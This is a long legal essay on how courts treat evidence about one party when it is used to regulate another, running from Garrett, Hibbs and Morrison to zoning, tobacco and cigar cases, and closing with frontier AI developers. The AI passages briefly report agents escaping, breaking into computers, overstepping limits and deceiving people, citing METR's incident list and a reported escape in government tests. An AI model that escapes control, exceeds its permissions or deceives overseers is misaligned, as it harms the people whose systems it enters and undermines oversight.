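In *Board of Trustees of the University of Alabama v. Garrett* (2001), five Supreme Court justices ruled for Alabama. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that most of the incidents in the record did not involve states. The employees' brief cited half a dozen that did. For instance, the University of North Carolina had refused to hire a health administrator because he was blind, and Kansas had fired a microfilmer who had epilepsy. Rehnquist doubted that all of these were unconstitutional, and he held that even if they were, they fell far short of showing a pattern.

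Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, counted roughly 300 examples of discrimination by state governments and listed the submissions to the task force in an appendix. The examples included inaccessible courthouses, schools that turned children away and buses that people in wheelchairs couldn't board. The Supreme Court majority replied in a footnote that only a small fraction concerned employment. It said that at most about 50 described conduct by states that might have violated the Constitution, and that most of those were too brief to judge.

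The majority also compared the examples with the size of the state workforce. States employed more than 4.5 million people in 1990, so 50 allegations would be one for every 90,000 employees. This is weak statistical evidence because people had volunteered the examples and nobody had surveyed state employers, so the true rate could have been far higher. But the government had to show a pattern, so the lack of a survey hurt its case more than Alabama's.

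The employees also wanted to use evidence about cities and counties, which the Fourteenth Amendment binds just as it binds states. Rehnquist refused, reasoning that local governments have no immunity for Congress to lift. Breyer answered that local officials often work under state supervision and that the two kinds of employer are similar. Rehnquist's argument about legal categories prevailed, but Breyer was right about the evidence, since a county personnel office is probably a better guide to a state personnel office than a private shop is.

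The other dispute was over prejudice in society at large. Breyer argued that state agencies are part of society, so there was no particular reason to think they had escaped its prejudices. Kennedy replied in a separate opinion that states can be free of prejudices their citizens hold. If states had been violating the Constitution, he would have expected to find many lawsuits alleging it, and he didn't. Reports by Congress's own committees also weakened Breyer's inference, because their list of areas where discrimination persisted described the one for jobs as "employment in the private sector".

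The decision did not change the law for private employers. Congress regulates them through its commerce power, which requires only that lawmakers had a rational basis for thinking that the activity affects the national economy. If a private or city hospital treated a nurse as Alabama treated Garrett, the nurse could still sue for money damages. Alabama also still had to obey the Act. The Supreme Court noted that the federal government could sue a state for damages, and that individuals could seek court orders against state officials.

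The same evidence about disability was enough to support money damages against private employers and cities, and court orders against states, but not enough to let state employees collect damages from the state.

The National Council on Disability's *ADA Policy Brief Series #8* (2003) criticizes the ruling as part of an agenda to limit Congress's power to pass civil rights laws. Breyer's complaint was narrower and is harder to dismiss. He wrote that the majority had reviewed Congress's work as if it came from an administrative agency, even though legislators routinely and properly draw general conclusions from anecdotes.

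### A survey of private employers

Two years later, the Court accepted evidence about private employers in a suit against a state. William Hibbs worked for Nevada's Department of Human Resources. In 1997 he took leave to care for his wife, who was recovering from a car accident and neck surgery. The department told him he had used up the 12 weeks of unpaid leave the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 allowed, and fired him when he didn't return. He sued under the Act.

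Congress passed the Family and Medical Leave Act partly to reduce sex discrimination. If employers give family leave only to women, women do more of the caring, which gives employers a reason to prefer men. In *Nevada Department of Human Resources v. Hibbs* (2003), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress had enough evidence of such discrimination by states to let Hibbs, a Nevada state employee, claim damages.

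The majority's main figures on leave policies came from federal Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys of private companies. In 1990, maternity leave policies covered 37 percent of the employees surveyed and paternity leave policies covered 18 percent, up from 33 and 16 percent a year earlier.

Rehnquist, who also wrote this opinion, said the figures showed a widening gap. The gap did grow from 17 to 19 percentage points, but women were about twice as likely as men to have coverage in both years, and men's coverage had grown at almost exactly the same rate as women's. Part of any maternity leave is also time to recover from childbirth, which an employer may lawfully give only to women. The survey is therefore decent evidence that employers treated mothers and fathers differently, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the difference was unlawful or whether it was getting worse.

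Rehnquist addressed the shift from private employers to governments in a footnote. Congress had also heard about a 50-state survey by a Yale research project, whose director testified that leave policies for public employees differed little from those in the private sector. Without that survey, the 37 and 18 percent figures would have been evidence only about private companies.

The majority had some direct evidence about states as well:

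- Fifteen states offered women up to a year of extended maternity leave, while four offered men the same. Recovery from childbirth usually takes four to eight weeks, so biology could not explain a year.
- Seven states had childcare leave provisions that applied only to women.
- Twelve states gave their employees no leave to care for a seriously ill relative.
- A lawyers' group had testified that men in both public and private jobs met "notoriously discriminatory treatment" when they asked for childcare leave.

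### Kennedy's and Scalia's objections

Kennedy, dissenting with Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, disputed the link between private employers and state governments. The Yale testimony dated from 1986, seven years before the Act, and concerned leave to look after a new baby, whereas Hibbs had wanted to look after his wife. Another study that the majority cited, on the discretion of individual supervisors, had examined federal agencies rather than state ones. The dissenters also quoted the Ninth Circuit, which had ruled for Hibbs but admitted that the studies did not document the precise kind of discrimination at issue.

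Kennedy then reviewed the state laws. Some gave women leave only for disability from pregnancy, and others gave men and women equal parental leave but no family leave, both of which are constitutional. That left three states, Massachusetts, Kansas and Tennessee, that gave parental leave to women alone, and he thought even those laws were weak evidence about family leave. Thirty states had adopted some form of family-care leave before Congress acted.

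Kennedy had the stronger argument about the statistics. The majority's best reply was that both kinds of leave involve the stereotype that caring for relatives is women's work, so an employer who applies it to caring for babies will probably apply it to caring for sick spouses. This inference is plausible, but the Court in *Garrett* had refused to make a similar one, that state officials shared society's prejudices.

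Scalia separately objected that Nevada should not be held liable for other states' conduct, even if all 49 had violated the Constitution. "There is no guilt by association," he wrote. Nevada had let employees of either sex request up to a year of unpaid leave well before the federal law existed. In his view, Congress may extend a remedy to conduct somewhat beyond the violation, but not to a party that committed none. He thought a state should be able to demand proof of its own wrongdoing.

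The majority did not answer this directly, beyond saying that Nevada's own generous leave policy did not matter given how limited leave was elsewhere. One practical answer is that if Congress first had to prove a violation by each state, a national law would need 50 separate records, and a state could escape by improving its policy shortly before the vote. Scalia's rule would protect innocent states but make national prevention nearly impossible.

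### Why the level of scrutiny changed the result

Seven of the nine justices voted for the state in both cases or against it in both. Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority both times, first for Alabama and then against Nevada. Rehnquist explained the difference by the level of scrutiny.

Courts review most unequal treatment by a state, including treatment of people with disabilities, under the rational basis test. Rehnquist accepted that a state could save money by refusing to adapt a building, and could do so "hardheadedly" and perhaps "hardheartedly", without violating the Constitution. To show a violation, a challenger has to rule out every reasonable explanation for the state's conduct, which a one-line complaint almost never does.

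Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a state treats people unequally by sex. The state must show that the distinction is closely connected to an important objective, and it may not rely on generalizations about men and women. A policy that gives mothers a year off and fathers nothing is therefore suspect on its face. The Supreme Court concluded that it was "easier for Congress to show a pattern" in *Hibbs* than in the disability case.

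Suppose Congress collects 100 cases in which state employers treated a group of workers worse than others. If the group is people with disabilities, the states may have a conceivable reason in 95 of the cases, which leaves five violations. If the group is one sex, the states may be able to justify only 20, which leaves 80. Equally good investigations would then show a pattern of violations only for sex discrimination.

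The remedies also differed, and under the *Boerne* test a narrower remedy needs less evidence. The disability law required employers to make existing facilities accessible and to prove undue hardship if they refused, which is much more than the Constitution requires. The family leave law provided 12 weeks of unpaid leave, excluded elected officials and their staffs, and limited damages to actual monetary losses.

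Two later decisions support Rehnquist's explanation. In one of them, *Tennessee v. Lane* (2004), a man who used a wheelchair had crawled up two flights of stairs to reach a county courtroom. He sued under a different part of the same disability law, which covered public services, and the Supreme Court let him claim damages from the state. Congress had relied largely on the same hearings and task force as in *Garrett*. But judges protect access to the courts more strictly than fair treatment at work, and many more of the task force's examples concerned public services than jobs.

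In *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), Daniel Coleman sued his state employer under the family leave law after it refused him leave for his own illness. He lost, even though Hibbs had won under the same Act. Four justices cited evidence that paid sick leave plans covered 95 percent of full-time state and local employees, and they found nothing to suggest that states gave sick leave to one sex and denied it to the other. Lawyers therefore can't assume that evidence that supports one section of a statute will also support another.

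Commentators have sometimes treated *Hibbs* as an exception. In *Real Discrimination?*, the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky contrasts it with earlier rulings that people could not use federal laws on patents, age discrimination or disability discrimination to sue states. The level of scrutiny explains much of the difference. Courts apply only rational basis review to age and disability discrimination, and the patent case depended on whether states had denied people due process.

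### Evidence about states, a remedy against individuals

The Supreme Court has also rejected the use of evidence about governments to justify a rule on private people. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, said that two football players had raped her in 1994. She sued them under the Violence Against Women Act, passed that year, which let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court.

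Congress had a great deal of evidence, including reports from task forces in 21 states, that state justice systems were unfair to women who reported rape or beatings. Police, prosecutors and judges often doubted these women and sometimes gave their attackers lighter treatment. The federal government argued that this bias denied women the equal protection of the laws, and that a federal lawsuit was a sensible remedy.

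In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), five justices disagreed. Rehnquist accepted that the record on bias was large, but it concerned state officials, and the law penalized the attackers rather than any Virginia official who might have mishandled Brzonkala's case. The law also applied nationwide, although Congress had not found the same bias in every state.

This was an old principle. *Boerne* recounts that in 1883 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against racial discrimination by private inns, theaters and railroads, because the Fourteenth Amendment let Congress correct what states did but not regulate private conduct directly. In 1964 Congress passed a similar ban, relying mainly on its power over commerce, and the Court upheld it within months. The result changed because Congress used a power that covers private businesses, not because those businesses had become more like states.

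Brzonkala's claim failed under the commerce power. Congress had collected evidence that violence against women kept them from working and traveling and raised medical costs, but the majority held that violent crime is not economic activity and that Congress could not regulate it based on its combined effects on the economy.

In his dissent, Breyer asked why Congress could not provide a remedy against private people where biased state officials had failed to provide one. If a woman's attacker went free because the police ignored her, a suit against him fits the harm quite well, since it gives her the hearing the state refused. The majority's answer depends on whom the amendment restrains, so better evidence of bias would not have changed it.

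Even after *Morrison*, evidence about a government can count against a private company. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court upheld a law aimed at a private company's app largely because of the Chinese government's record. Congress had power over the app's business in the United States, and Chinese law tied the company to the government. In *Morrison*, Congress had no power over Brzonkala's attackers, so the Court never had to decide how closely they were connected to the officials.

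### Too few examples, and examples that were too old

Evidence can be about the right party and still be too thin to support a law, as in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). Frederick Allen had spent years filming the recovery of Blackbeard's ship, the *Queen Anne's Revenge*, off North Carolina. He said the state put some of his videos and photographs online without permission, and he sued under a 1990 law that let copyright owners claim damages from states. The record behind that law was about states, but it contained hardly any examples of infringement.

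Before passing that law, Congress had asked the head of the Copyright Office to investigate. He found only 12 possible cases of copying by states and told Congress that the problem wasn't widespread. The Court looked for copying that violated the Constitution, meaning copying that was intentional or at least reckless and for which state law offered the owner no adequate remedy. Only two of the 12 cases even appeared intentional. All nine justices agreed that Allen could not use the law against North Carolina.

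Under ordinary copyright law, Allen could have sued a private website for the same copying, even if the website had made an honest mistake. Congress did not need evidence of misconduct by websites to give him that right. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress could try again to allow such suits against states if it gathered better evidence and tailored the remedy to it.

*Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) concerned outdated evidence. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and localities to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress's formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 election. Congress later added data from 1968 and 1972, but nothing more recent.

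The early evidence was overwhelming. The Supreme Court cited it as a model in *Garrett*, noting a gap of 50 percentage points between white and Black voter registration in some states. In Mississippi in 1965, about 70 percent of white adults and fewer than 7 percent of Black adults had registered. By 2004, the figures were 72 percent for white adults and 76 percent for Black adults.

In 2006, after compiling a record of more than 15,000 pages, Congress renewed the approval requirement for another 25 years but kept the old formula for deciding which places to cover. Five justices struck the formula down. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had to use current conditions to justify treating some states differently from others. In his view, Congress had collected new evidence but had not used it to decide which places to cover.

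Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that conditions had improved partly because the law was working. The Justice Department had blocked more than 700 discriminatory changes between 1982 and 2006. Ending the law because it had worked, she wrote, was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you weren't getting wet. She was right that a low rate of harm under a rule doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission faced the same problem with magnets. But Roberts had a good point about the formula, because data from 1972 can't show which counties most needed watching in 2013, even if some did.

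### What decides whether evidence transfers

How much legal protection the regulated party has usually matters more than the quality of the data. The state won in *Garrett* although some of the examples, which were often vague, concerned the employers that the law would have exposed to damages, and the state lost in *Hibbs* although the main statistics described other employers. In *Morrison*, Congress had detailed reports from 21 states, but they could support a remedy only against a state.

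The law can protect a party from legislation in two ways. First, it can deny the legislature power over that party, or make that power depend on proof of past wrongdoing. Congress can regulate a private employer without such proof, but it usually can't expose a state to damages without it. Second, the level of scrutiny determines how many of the incidents count as wrongdoing.

| Case | Source party | Target party | Outcome | Main reason |
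|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boerne* (1997) | Mostly states and cities whose general laws burdened religion | States and cities | Law failed | No recent pattern of persecution, and a remedy covering every law |
| *Garrett* (2001) | Mostly parties other than states | States | No damages | Half a dozen state examples, under rational basis review |
| The same disability law | The same parties | Private employers | Still in force | The commerce power needs no pattern of violations |
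| *Hibbs* (2003) | Private employers, with some evidence about states | States | Damages allowed | Intermediate scrutiny, a survey linking the two and a narrow remedy |
| *Morrison* (2000) | State justice systems | Private individuals | Law failed | The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states |
| *Allen* (2020) | States | States | No damages | A dozen possible examples, two of them apparently intentional |
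| *Shelby County* (2013) | States and localities in the 1960s and 1970s | Largely the same places today | Formula failed | Data too old to justify treating states differently |

Data quality still matters when the protection is strong. Better evidence might have saved the copyright law, and a formula based on recent data might have saved the approval requirement, but better data would probably not have saved Brzonkala's claim.

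In *Hibbs*, the main link between the figures on companies and the states was a 50-state survey that took up one footnote. Anyone applying evidence about one kind of party to another can often compare the two directly with little work, and the comparison answers the objection an opponent is most likely to raise. Congress would have had a much stronger case with a comparison from 1992 that covered leave to care for sick relatives.

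### Companies, state universities and AI agents

Suppose Congress passed a law that let anyone sue the operator of an AI agent that broke into their computer. The law would cover both frontier AI developers and state universities, and Congress would cite the dozens of known escapes as evidence for it.

The developers would be very unlikely to succeed by relying on *Garrett*. Training models and selling access to them is economic activity, so Congress could use its commerce power and would not need the Fourteenth Amendment. The law would regulate conduct, and a court would normally require only a rational basis. A developer with no known escapes could fairly raise Scalia's objection about guilt by association with legislators. The objection would probably fail in court, because Scalia was defending states' immunity, and under rational basis review a legislature may regulate a whole industry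 without proving that each company has done harm.

State universities would be in a much stronger position. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic are not evidence that states have violated the Constitution. Even evidence about the universities themselves might not be enough. If their agents had accidentally broken into a hundred computers, most of the break-ins would probably not be constitutional violations, for the same reason that innocent copying didn't count in *Allen*. Congress would then have far more reason to worry about universities than it does today, but people still probably couldn't collect damages from them under this law.

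Congress could still enforce its rules against the universities through suits by the federal government or court orders against officials, both of which remained available after *Garrett*. It could also make universities accept lawsuits as a condition of federal funding. An appeals court later let Garrett herself continue under an older disability law because her university had accepted such a condition by taking federal money. A state legislature has an easier task, since a state can consent to suits against its own universities.

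A state can more easily use evidence about governments to justify rules on developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an escape during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. *Morrison* would not stop California from using that report to support the example duty, because the state isn't enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment when it regulates a company. The company could still argue that the institute's test environment was unlike its own, so California should be ready to compare the two.

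A developer has one protection, the First Amendment, that can raise the amount of evidence a state needs. But even if a court applied intermediate scrutiny to the example duty, the state's burden would be lighter than proving a pattern of constitutional violations, and these cases don't limit the state to evidence about the developer that sued.

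## Using evidence from other places, firms and industries

A private company can't claim a state's immunity, but it can object that the evidence behind a rule is about someone else. Lawmakers often rely on evidence from elsewhere, because local studies cost money and sometimes there is nothing local to study yet. In two decisions three years apart, the Supreme Court let one city rely freely on such evidence but gave it almost no weight when another city did the same.

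### Two cities

In 1980 Renton, Washington, had about 32,000 residents and no adult movie theaters. The mayor suggested zoning rules in case any opened. A council committee held hearings and looked at what nearby Seattle and other cities had done. In 1981 the council barred adult theaters within 1,000 feet of homes, churches and parks and within a mile of schools. The owners of two downtown theaters, who planned to show adult films, sued.

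The Ninth Circuit ruled against the city of Renton because the city had no studies of its own problems. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a city needs no new study if it uses evidence "reasonably believed to be relevant" to its problem. Seattle had studied the neighborhoods around its adult theaters, and experts had testified about the harm in a state court. Renton's council had a published opinion summarizing those findings. Seattle had chosen a different kind of zoning, but Rehnquist thought this cast no doubt on Seattle's findings about the harm.

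Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that Renton had never reviewed the studies. Nobody had recorded the testimony at its hearings, and the council added written findings only after the owners sued. He warned that a city can always find another city with a similar ordinance and use it afterwards to justify its own. His criticism of Renton's process is fair, since reading Seattle's study would have taken little effort. But Brennan also wanted proof about Renton itself, and a city with no adult theaters can't measure their effects until they open.

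The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). In 1983 Richmond, Virginia, began requiring the main contractors on its construction projects to give at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned subcontractors. Croson submitted the only bid, $126,530, for a job installing toilets at the city jail. After the deadline, one minority-owned firm offered to supply the fixtures, but using it would have added $7,663.16 to the cost. The city refused to waive the requirement or raise the contract price, and Croson sued.

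Richmond's main evidence was that half its residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had won only 0.67 percent of its main construction contracts in five years. Local contractors' associations had almost no minority members. A councilman said discrimination was widespread in the industry, and Congress had found in 1977 that past discrimination was holding back minority builders nationally.

The Court struck down the plan by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Richmond needed a "strong basis in evidence" to conclude that it had discrimination to remedy. She thought the city had made the wrong comparison, because most residents aren't qualified for a construction contract. In her view, it should have compared the number of qualified minority firms with the share of work they received, but it knew neither figure. The city manager had also testified that minority firms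 took part in 7 to 8 percent of city contracts, and in 17 to 22 percent of projects under one grant program.

The choice of comparison changes the apparent size of the problem enormously. Richmond's figures suggest a gap of about 75 to one:

50 / 0.67 = 75

An opponent had told the council that minorities owned 4.7 percent of construction firms nationwide. Using that figure, the gap is seven to one:

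4.7 / 0.67 = 7

A ratio of seven to one would still have been worth investigating. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that past exclusion had left few minority firms qualified, so counting only qualified firms would hide the harm. He was right about that danger, but the population figure couldn't show how much of the gap came from exclusion. Without knowing that, the city couldn't justify choosing 30 percent rather than 10 or 50.

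O'Connor also gave little weight to the national finding. Congress had recognized that the problem varied from market to market, since it allowed waivers in its own program. She reasoned that if a congressional report were enough, any city could adopt a quota. Marshall cited *Renton* and objected that the majority was making cities "reinvent the evidentiary wheel". The majority answered that cities cannot share findings of discrimination as they share information about zoning.

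### Why the answers differ

As in *Garrett* and *Hibbs*, the Court applied different levels of scrutiny in the two cases. Richmond classified people by race, which triggers strict scrutiny. The Court applied an intermediate test to Renton's ordinance because it saw the ordinance as aimed at the theaters' effects on their surroundings rather than at the films.

The two cities also had to prove different things. Renton had to predict what a type of business does to a neighborhood, and if adult theaters drive away shoppers in Seattle, they will probably do the same in Renton. Richmond had to show that people in its own construction industry had discriminated, and how much damage they had done. Its city manager had testified about discrimination in Pittsburgh, where he came from, but that wasn't evidence of what builders in Richmond had done. Evidence of how a harm comes about is generally easier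 to use elsewhere than evidence of who has done wrong.

An AI company that quoted *Croson* against the example duty would therefore be relying on a case about racial classifications. A legislature should still consider the decision when drafting findings. It can use evidence from elsewhere to show that a certain kind of test environment tends to fail, but it needs evidence about a particular company to say that the company hid its failures.

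### When the challenger has an answer

*Renton* did not explain what happens if a company produces its own evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books, Inc.* (2002), where Los Angeles had used evidence about one kind of business against another.

In 1977 Los Angeles studied its adult businesses. Police figures showed that from 1965 to 1975, robberies grew three times faster and prostitution 15 times faster in Hollywood, which had the most adult businesses, than in the city as a whole. The city required adult businesses to stay at least 1,000 feet apart. It later realized that an owner could still put several under one roof, and it banned that in 1983. Two bookstores with video booths sued, arguing that the study covered neighborhoods with many separate shops and so was not evidence about a single shop that combined two businesses.

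O'Connor, writing for four justices, described an exchange in three steps:

1. The city offers evidence that fairly supports its reason for the rule. It doesn't have to rule out every other explanation.
2. The challenger tries to cast direct doubt on that reason, either by showing that the evidence doesn't support it or by producing evidence against the city's facts. If the challenger fails, the city has done enough.
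3. If the challenger succeeds, the city must add evidence that renews support for its reason.

She warned that a city can't "get away with shoddy data or reasoning", but she thought Los Angeles had passed the first step. The city argued that a cluster of adult businesses attracts crowds, as a shopping mall does, and that the crowds attract crime whether or not there are walls between the shops. The bookstores had complained that the study didn't prove this, but they offered no data and no other explanation, so the city was entitled to continue with the case.

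Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote in the Supreme Court's decision. In a separate opinion, he agreed that a city needs very little evidence at the outset. But he wrote that the city must expect its ordinance to reduce crime without greatly reducing speech, so it couldn't rely on stores closing. He imagined two neighboring stores that together draw 100 customers a day and a group of thieves. If the stores moved apart, each might draw 49 customers, too few to interest the thieves. Kennedy wrote that the ordinance might be unconstitutional if a trial showed such assumptions to be wrong.

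Justice David Souter wanted data showing that splitting up combined stores would reduce crime. In 1991 he accepted evidence about adult theaters as a reason to regulate nude dancing, but he later wrote that he had asked for too little evidence. O'Connor replied that a city trying something new can't have data on whether it works. Los Angeles apparently had no stand-alone video arcades to compare with the combined stores.

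O'Connor's answer is reasonable for a first attempt, but the Hollywood figures were weak evidence that adult bookstores caused the rise in crime. Hollywood differs from the rest of Los Angeles in many ways, and its crime might have grown quickly without them. The bookstores' owners could have tested this by comparing Hollywood's crime rates with those of a nightlife district that had few adult businesses.

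The second step is hard for challengers. California Planning & Development Report quotes a federal appeals court as requiring a challenger to "convincingly discredit the foundation" of the government's justification. The Los Angeles bookstores later won a ruling without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed it in 2011. According to FindLaw's *Alameda Books v. City of Los Angeles* (2011), the lower court should not have decided at that stage that the stores had "actual and convincing" evidence against the city's reasoning. A company that expects to challenge a rule that rests on evidence from elsewhere should therefore start collecting its own data before the rule passes.

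### From cigarettes to cigars

In 1999 the attorney general of Massachusetts banned outdoor advertising of cigarettes, smokeless tobacco and cigars within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. Federal law prevented states from regulating cigarette advertising in this way, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001) whether the ban could stand for smokeless tobacco and cigars.

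The most striking evidence was about cigarettes. In one study, 72 percent of six-year-olds recognized Joe Camel, the cartoon character in Camel's advertising, and Camel's share of the youth market rose from 4 to 13 percent after he appeared. Makers of smokeless tobacco complained of a "lack of parity" between their product and cigarettes, and cigar makers listed differences between cigars and cigarettes and in how the two were marketed.

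The Court looked for evidence about each product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found that the smokeless tobacco industry increased its sales tenfold in the 1970s and 1980s by targeting young males. Massachusetts could use the FDA's research even though the Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority to regulate tobacco.

The cigar evidence was much newer. Nobody had collected data on underage cigar smoking before 1996, and the FDA had left cigars out of its proposed advertising rules in 1995, partly because young people mostly used other tobacco products. But in 1998 the National Cancer Institute reported that cigar use among minors was rising, and that in some states it had overtaken their use of smokeless tobacco. There was also evidence that advertising increased cigar sales. After Congress banned cigarette advertising on television, makers of small cigars began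 advertising there, and their sales rose sharply.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the intermediate test for commercial speech and found this evidence enough to show a real problem with both products. It noted that it had previously accepted studies and anecdotes from "different locales altogether". Massachusetts might well have lost on cigars if it had defended the same ban in 1995, with little more than evidence about cigarettes.

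The state lost anyway because it had borrowed the remedy as well, with the attorney general apparently copying the FDA's 1,000-foot distance without considering its effect in cities. The companies calculated that the ban would rule out advertising in 87 to 91 percent of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. The attorney general disputed that figure, which seems to include the effect of other zoning rules, but conceded that the ban covered a substantial area. The ban also applied to signs of any size and even to spoken statements outdoors.

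Renton had closed nearly 95 percent of its land to adult theaters and won. The Court didn't explain this contrast, but a plausible reason is that customers can travel across town to a theater, while an advertisement works only where people see it. A distance or threshold copied from another law needs its own justification, even when the evidence of harm also applies.

### From companies to investment funds

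Sometimes the group a rule would cover already has a protection that the group the evidence comes from lacks. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to make it easier for shareholders to challenge a company's directors. A shareholder or group that had held at least 3 percent of the voting stock for three years could have its own candidates listed in the company's voting materials. National Law Review's *Appeals Court Vacates SEC's Proxy Access Rule* notes that the rule covered investment companies, such as mutual funds, as well as ordinary public companies.

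In *Business Roundtable v. S.E.C.* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's proxy access rule. The SEC's case was poor even for ordinary companies. As Hamilton (2011) explains, the agency assumed shareholders would use the rule often when it estimated the benefits, but rarely when it estimated the costs. It also had too little data to show that electing directors nominated by shareholders would improve a company's performance.

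The SEC also had not properly considered whether the new rule was less necessary for funds, whose investors already have special protections under the Investment Company Act of 1940. Fund investors may have needed the rule anyway, but the SEC had to explain why those protections were inadequate. A legislature would face less pressure to explain this, because the SEC's duty to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and investment came from the agency's own statutes (Justia, *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC*, 2011).

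### Four questions about borrowed evidence

Together, these decisions suggest four questions for anyone who wants to use evidence about one group of companies to regulate another, although no court has combined the decisions into a single test.

1. **Is the harmful mechanism the same?** Los Angeles could say in a sentence how adult businesses attracted crime, and the explanation worked equally well for shops with or without a wall between them. If nobody can describe the mechanism, nobody can check whether it applies to the target.
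2. **Are the incentives the same?** Cigar makers, like cigarette makers, gained from attracting young customers, and they took up television advertising when cigarette makers had to stop. Evidence about companies that profit from a harmful practice is weaker against companies that don't.
3. **Do existing safeguards differ?** Fund investors had the Investment Company Act. Richmond had banned discrimination by city contractors since 1975, and it offered no evidence that any of them had broken that rule.
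4. **Has the target had a chance to rebut?** The people who know most about how the target differs usually work there. A lawmaker who publishes the borrowed evidence and asks for corrections will find out about those differences before a judge does.

The evidence can still be useful if the answer is unfavorable, because the lawmaker then knows what is left to study, perhaps with a direct comparison like the leave survey in *Hibbs*.

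### The questions applied to premium cigars

The FDA's attempt to regulate premium cigars, which are usually hand-rolled, shows how a rule can fail because of a single unanswered question. A 2009 law gave the agency authority over tobacco and let it extend that authority to further products. In 2014 the agency proposed either covering all cigars or exempting premium ones. In 2016 it chose to cover them all, and cigar makers sued.

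The mechanism of harm was partly the same, since all cigars produce harmful smoke, but the damage depends on how much smoke a person takes in. The D.C. Circuit (2025) recounts that commenters discussed two studies and stressed that people typically smoke premium cigars less than once a day. Suppose one person smokes 14 ordinary cigars a week and another smokes two premium cigars a week. If risk rose in proportion to the number smoked, figures for the first person would overstate the second person's risk by a factor of seven. The real relationship may be less simple, and health groups including the American Lung Association (2024) argue in a brief that premium cigars still carry a significant risk of disease and addiction. Evidence about cigars in general was therefore a good reason to consider regulating premium cigars, but a poor measure of how much harm they did.

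Every cigar maker benefits if more people smoke, but it is less clear whether makers of expensive cigars try to attract teenagers. The health groups say young people do use premium cigars, while the figures in *Lorillard* concerned young people's use of cigars in general. The FDA could have settled much of this with a survey asking young smokers which brands they used.

The facts about safeguards favored the FDA. Unlike fund investors, premium cigar smokers had no special law protecting them, so the agency had no obvious reason to think they needed its rules less.

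The FDA asked for evidence that might justify an exemption, as it was entitled to do, but the Yale Journal on Regulation explains that it then had to respond to what people sent. Instead, it adopted the rule on the false premise that there was no evidence of any difference between premium cigar smokers and others. In January 2025 the D.C. Circuit called this reasoning "factually incorrect", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Rule Regulating Premium Cigars Swept Aside by Appeals Court* (2025). In the terms of *Alameda Books*, the challengers had taken the second step, but the FDA never took the third, which was to rebut their evidence.

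By 2022, courts had ruled against the FDA's requirements for health warnings on premium cigars and for review of them before sale, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Cigar Association of America v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2022). In 2023 the same court threw out the whole rule as it applied to premium cigars. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2025 but told the lower court to reconsider which cigars count as premium, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Appellate Court Agrees That FDA Cannot Regulate Premium Cigars* (2025). In the district court's *Cigar Association of America v. FDA* (2026), the judge wrote that this was "(hopefully)" the last chapter of a ten-year dispute.

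The courts did not find that premium cigars were safe. The FDA could have accepted that people smoke them less often, estimated the remaining risk and explained why it was still high enough to regulate. It could also have set lighter requirements for them. In either case, the FDA would have had to answer the two studies properly in 2016, and the rule would have had a much better chance of surviving.

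## Applying evidence to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are private companies, so they lack the immunity that protected Alabama and North Carolina. A legislature needs very little proof to regulate how they run tests or hire auditors, and considerably more to make them publish or report information. Even when a court lets a legislature rely on evidence from elsewhere, lawmakers still have to judge whether that evidence is good and whether facts about one company, product or customer are a fair guide to another.

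### An unusual group to regulate

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US firms building the most advanced systems at five to ten. A state can therefore question every developer rather than a sample. But percentages mean little for such a small group. If two of eight developers have disclosed an escape, a disclosure by a third raises the share from 25 to 37.5 percent. Removing company names from the data also does little to hide which company is which.

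Frontier AI developers' products change quickly. Benzene was the same chemical in 1987, when OSHA returned to it, as in 1978, when the agency had tried to regulate it. An AI regulator that took nine years would be writing rules for models no longer in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini, released only a few months after the full-size o1, matched it in mathematics and coding.

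Developers also hold most of the evidence about themselves. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents that METR found while testing models that developers had shared with it, so a developer that shared no models could not appear among those 18. In 25 of the documented incidents, the agent overstepped its limits and deceived someone. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. A developer that wants to know what its agents did can therefore usually find out.

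### Company, model or use

Every rule needs a trigger, and the trigger determines what the evidence should be about.

| Trigger | Evidence that fits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company | How the developer tests, monitors and secures its models | A duty to report escapes |
| The model | Test results for that model | A ban on releasing models with dangerous biology skills |
| The use | What happens when people use AI for that purpose | Limits on AI in military targeting |

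Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate by company, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. They point out that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1 did better partly because it used more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Lawyers could also argue about what counts as training. If a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it, one state could count the wasted computation while another doesn't, and then only one of them would cover the model.

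They also criticize rules triggered by use, because the compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI.

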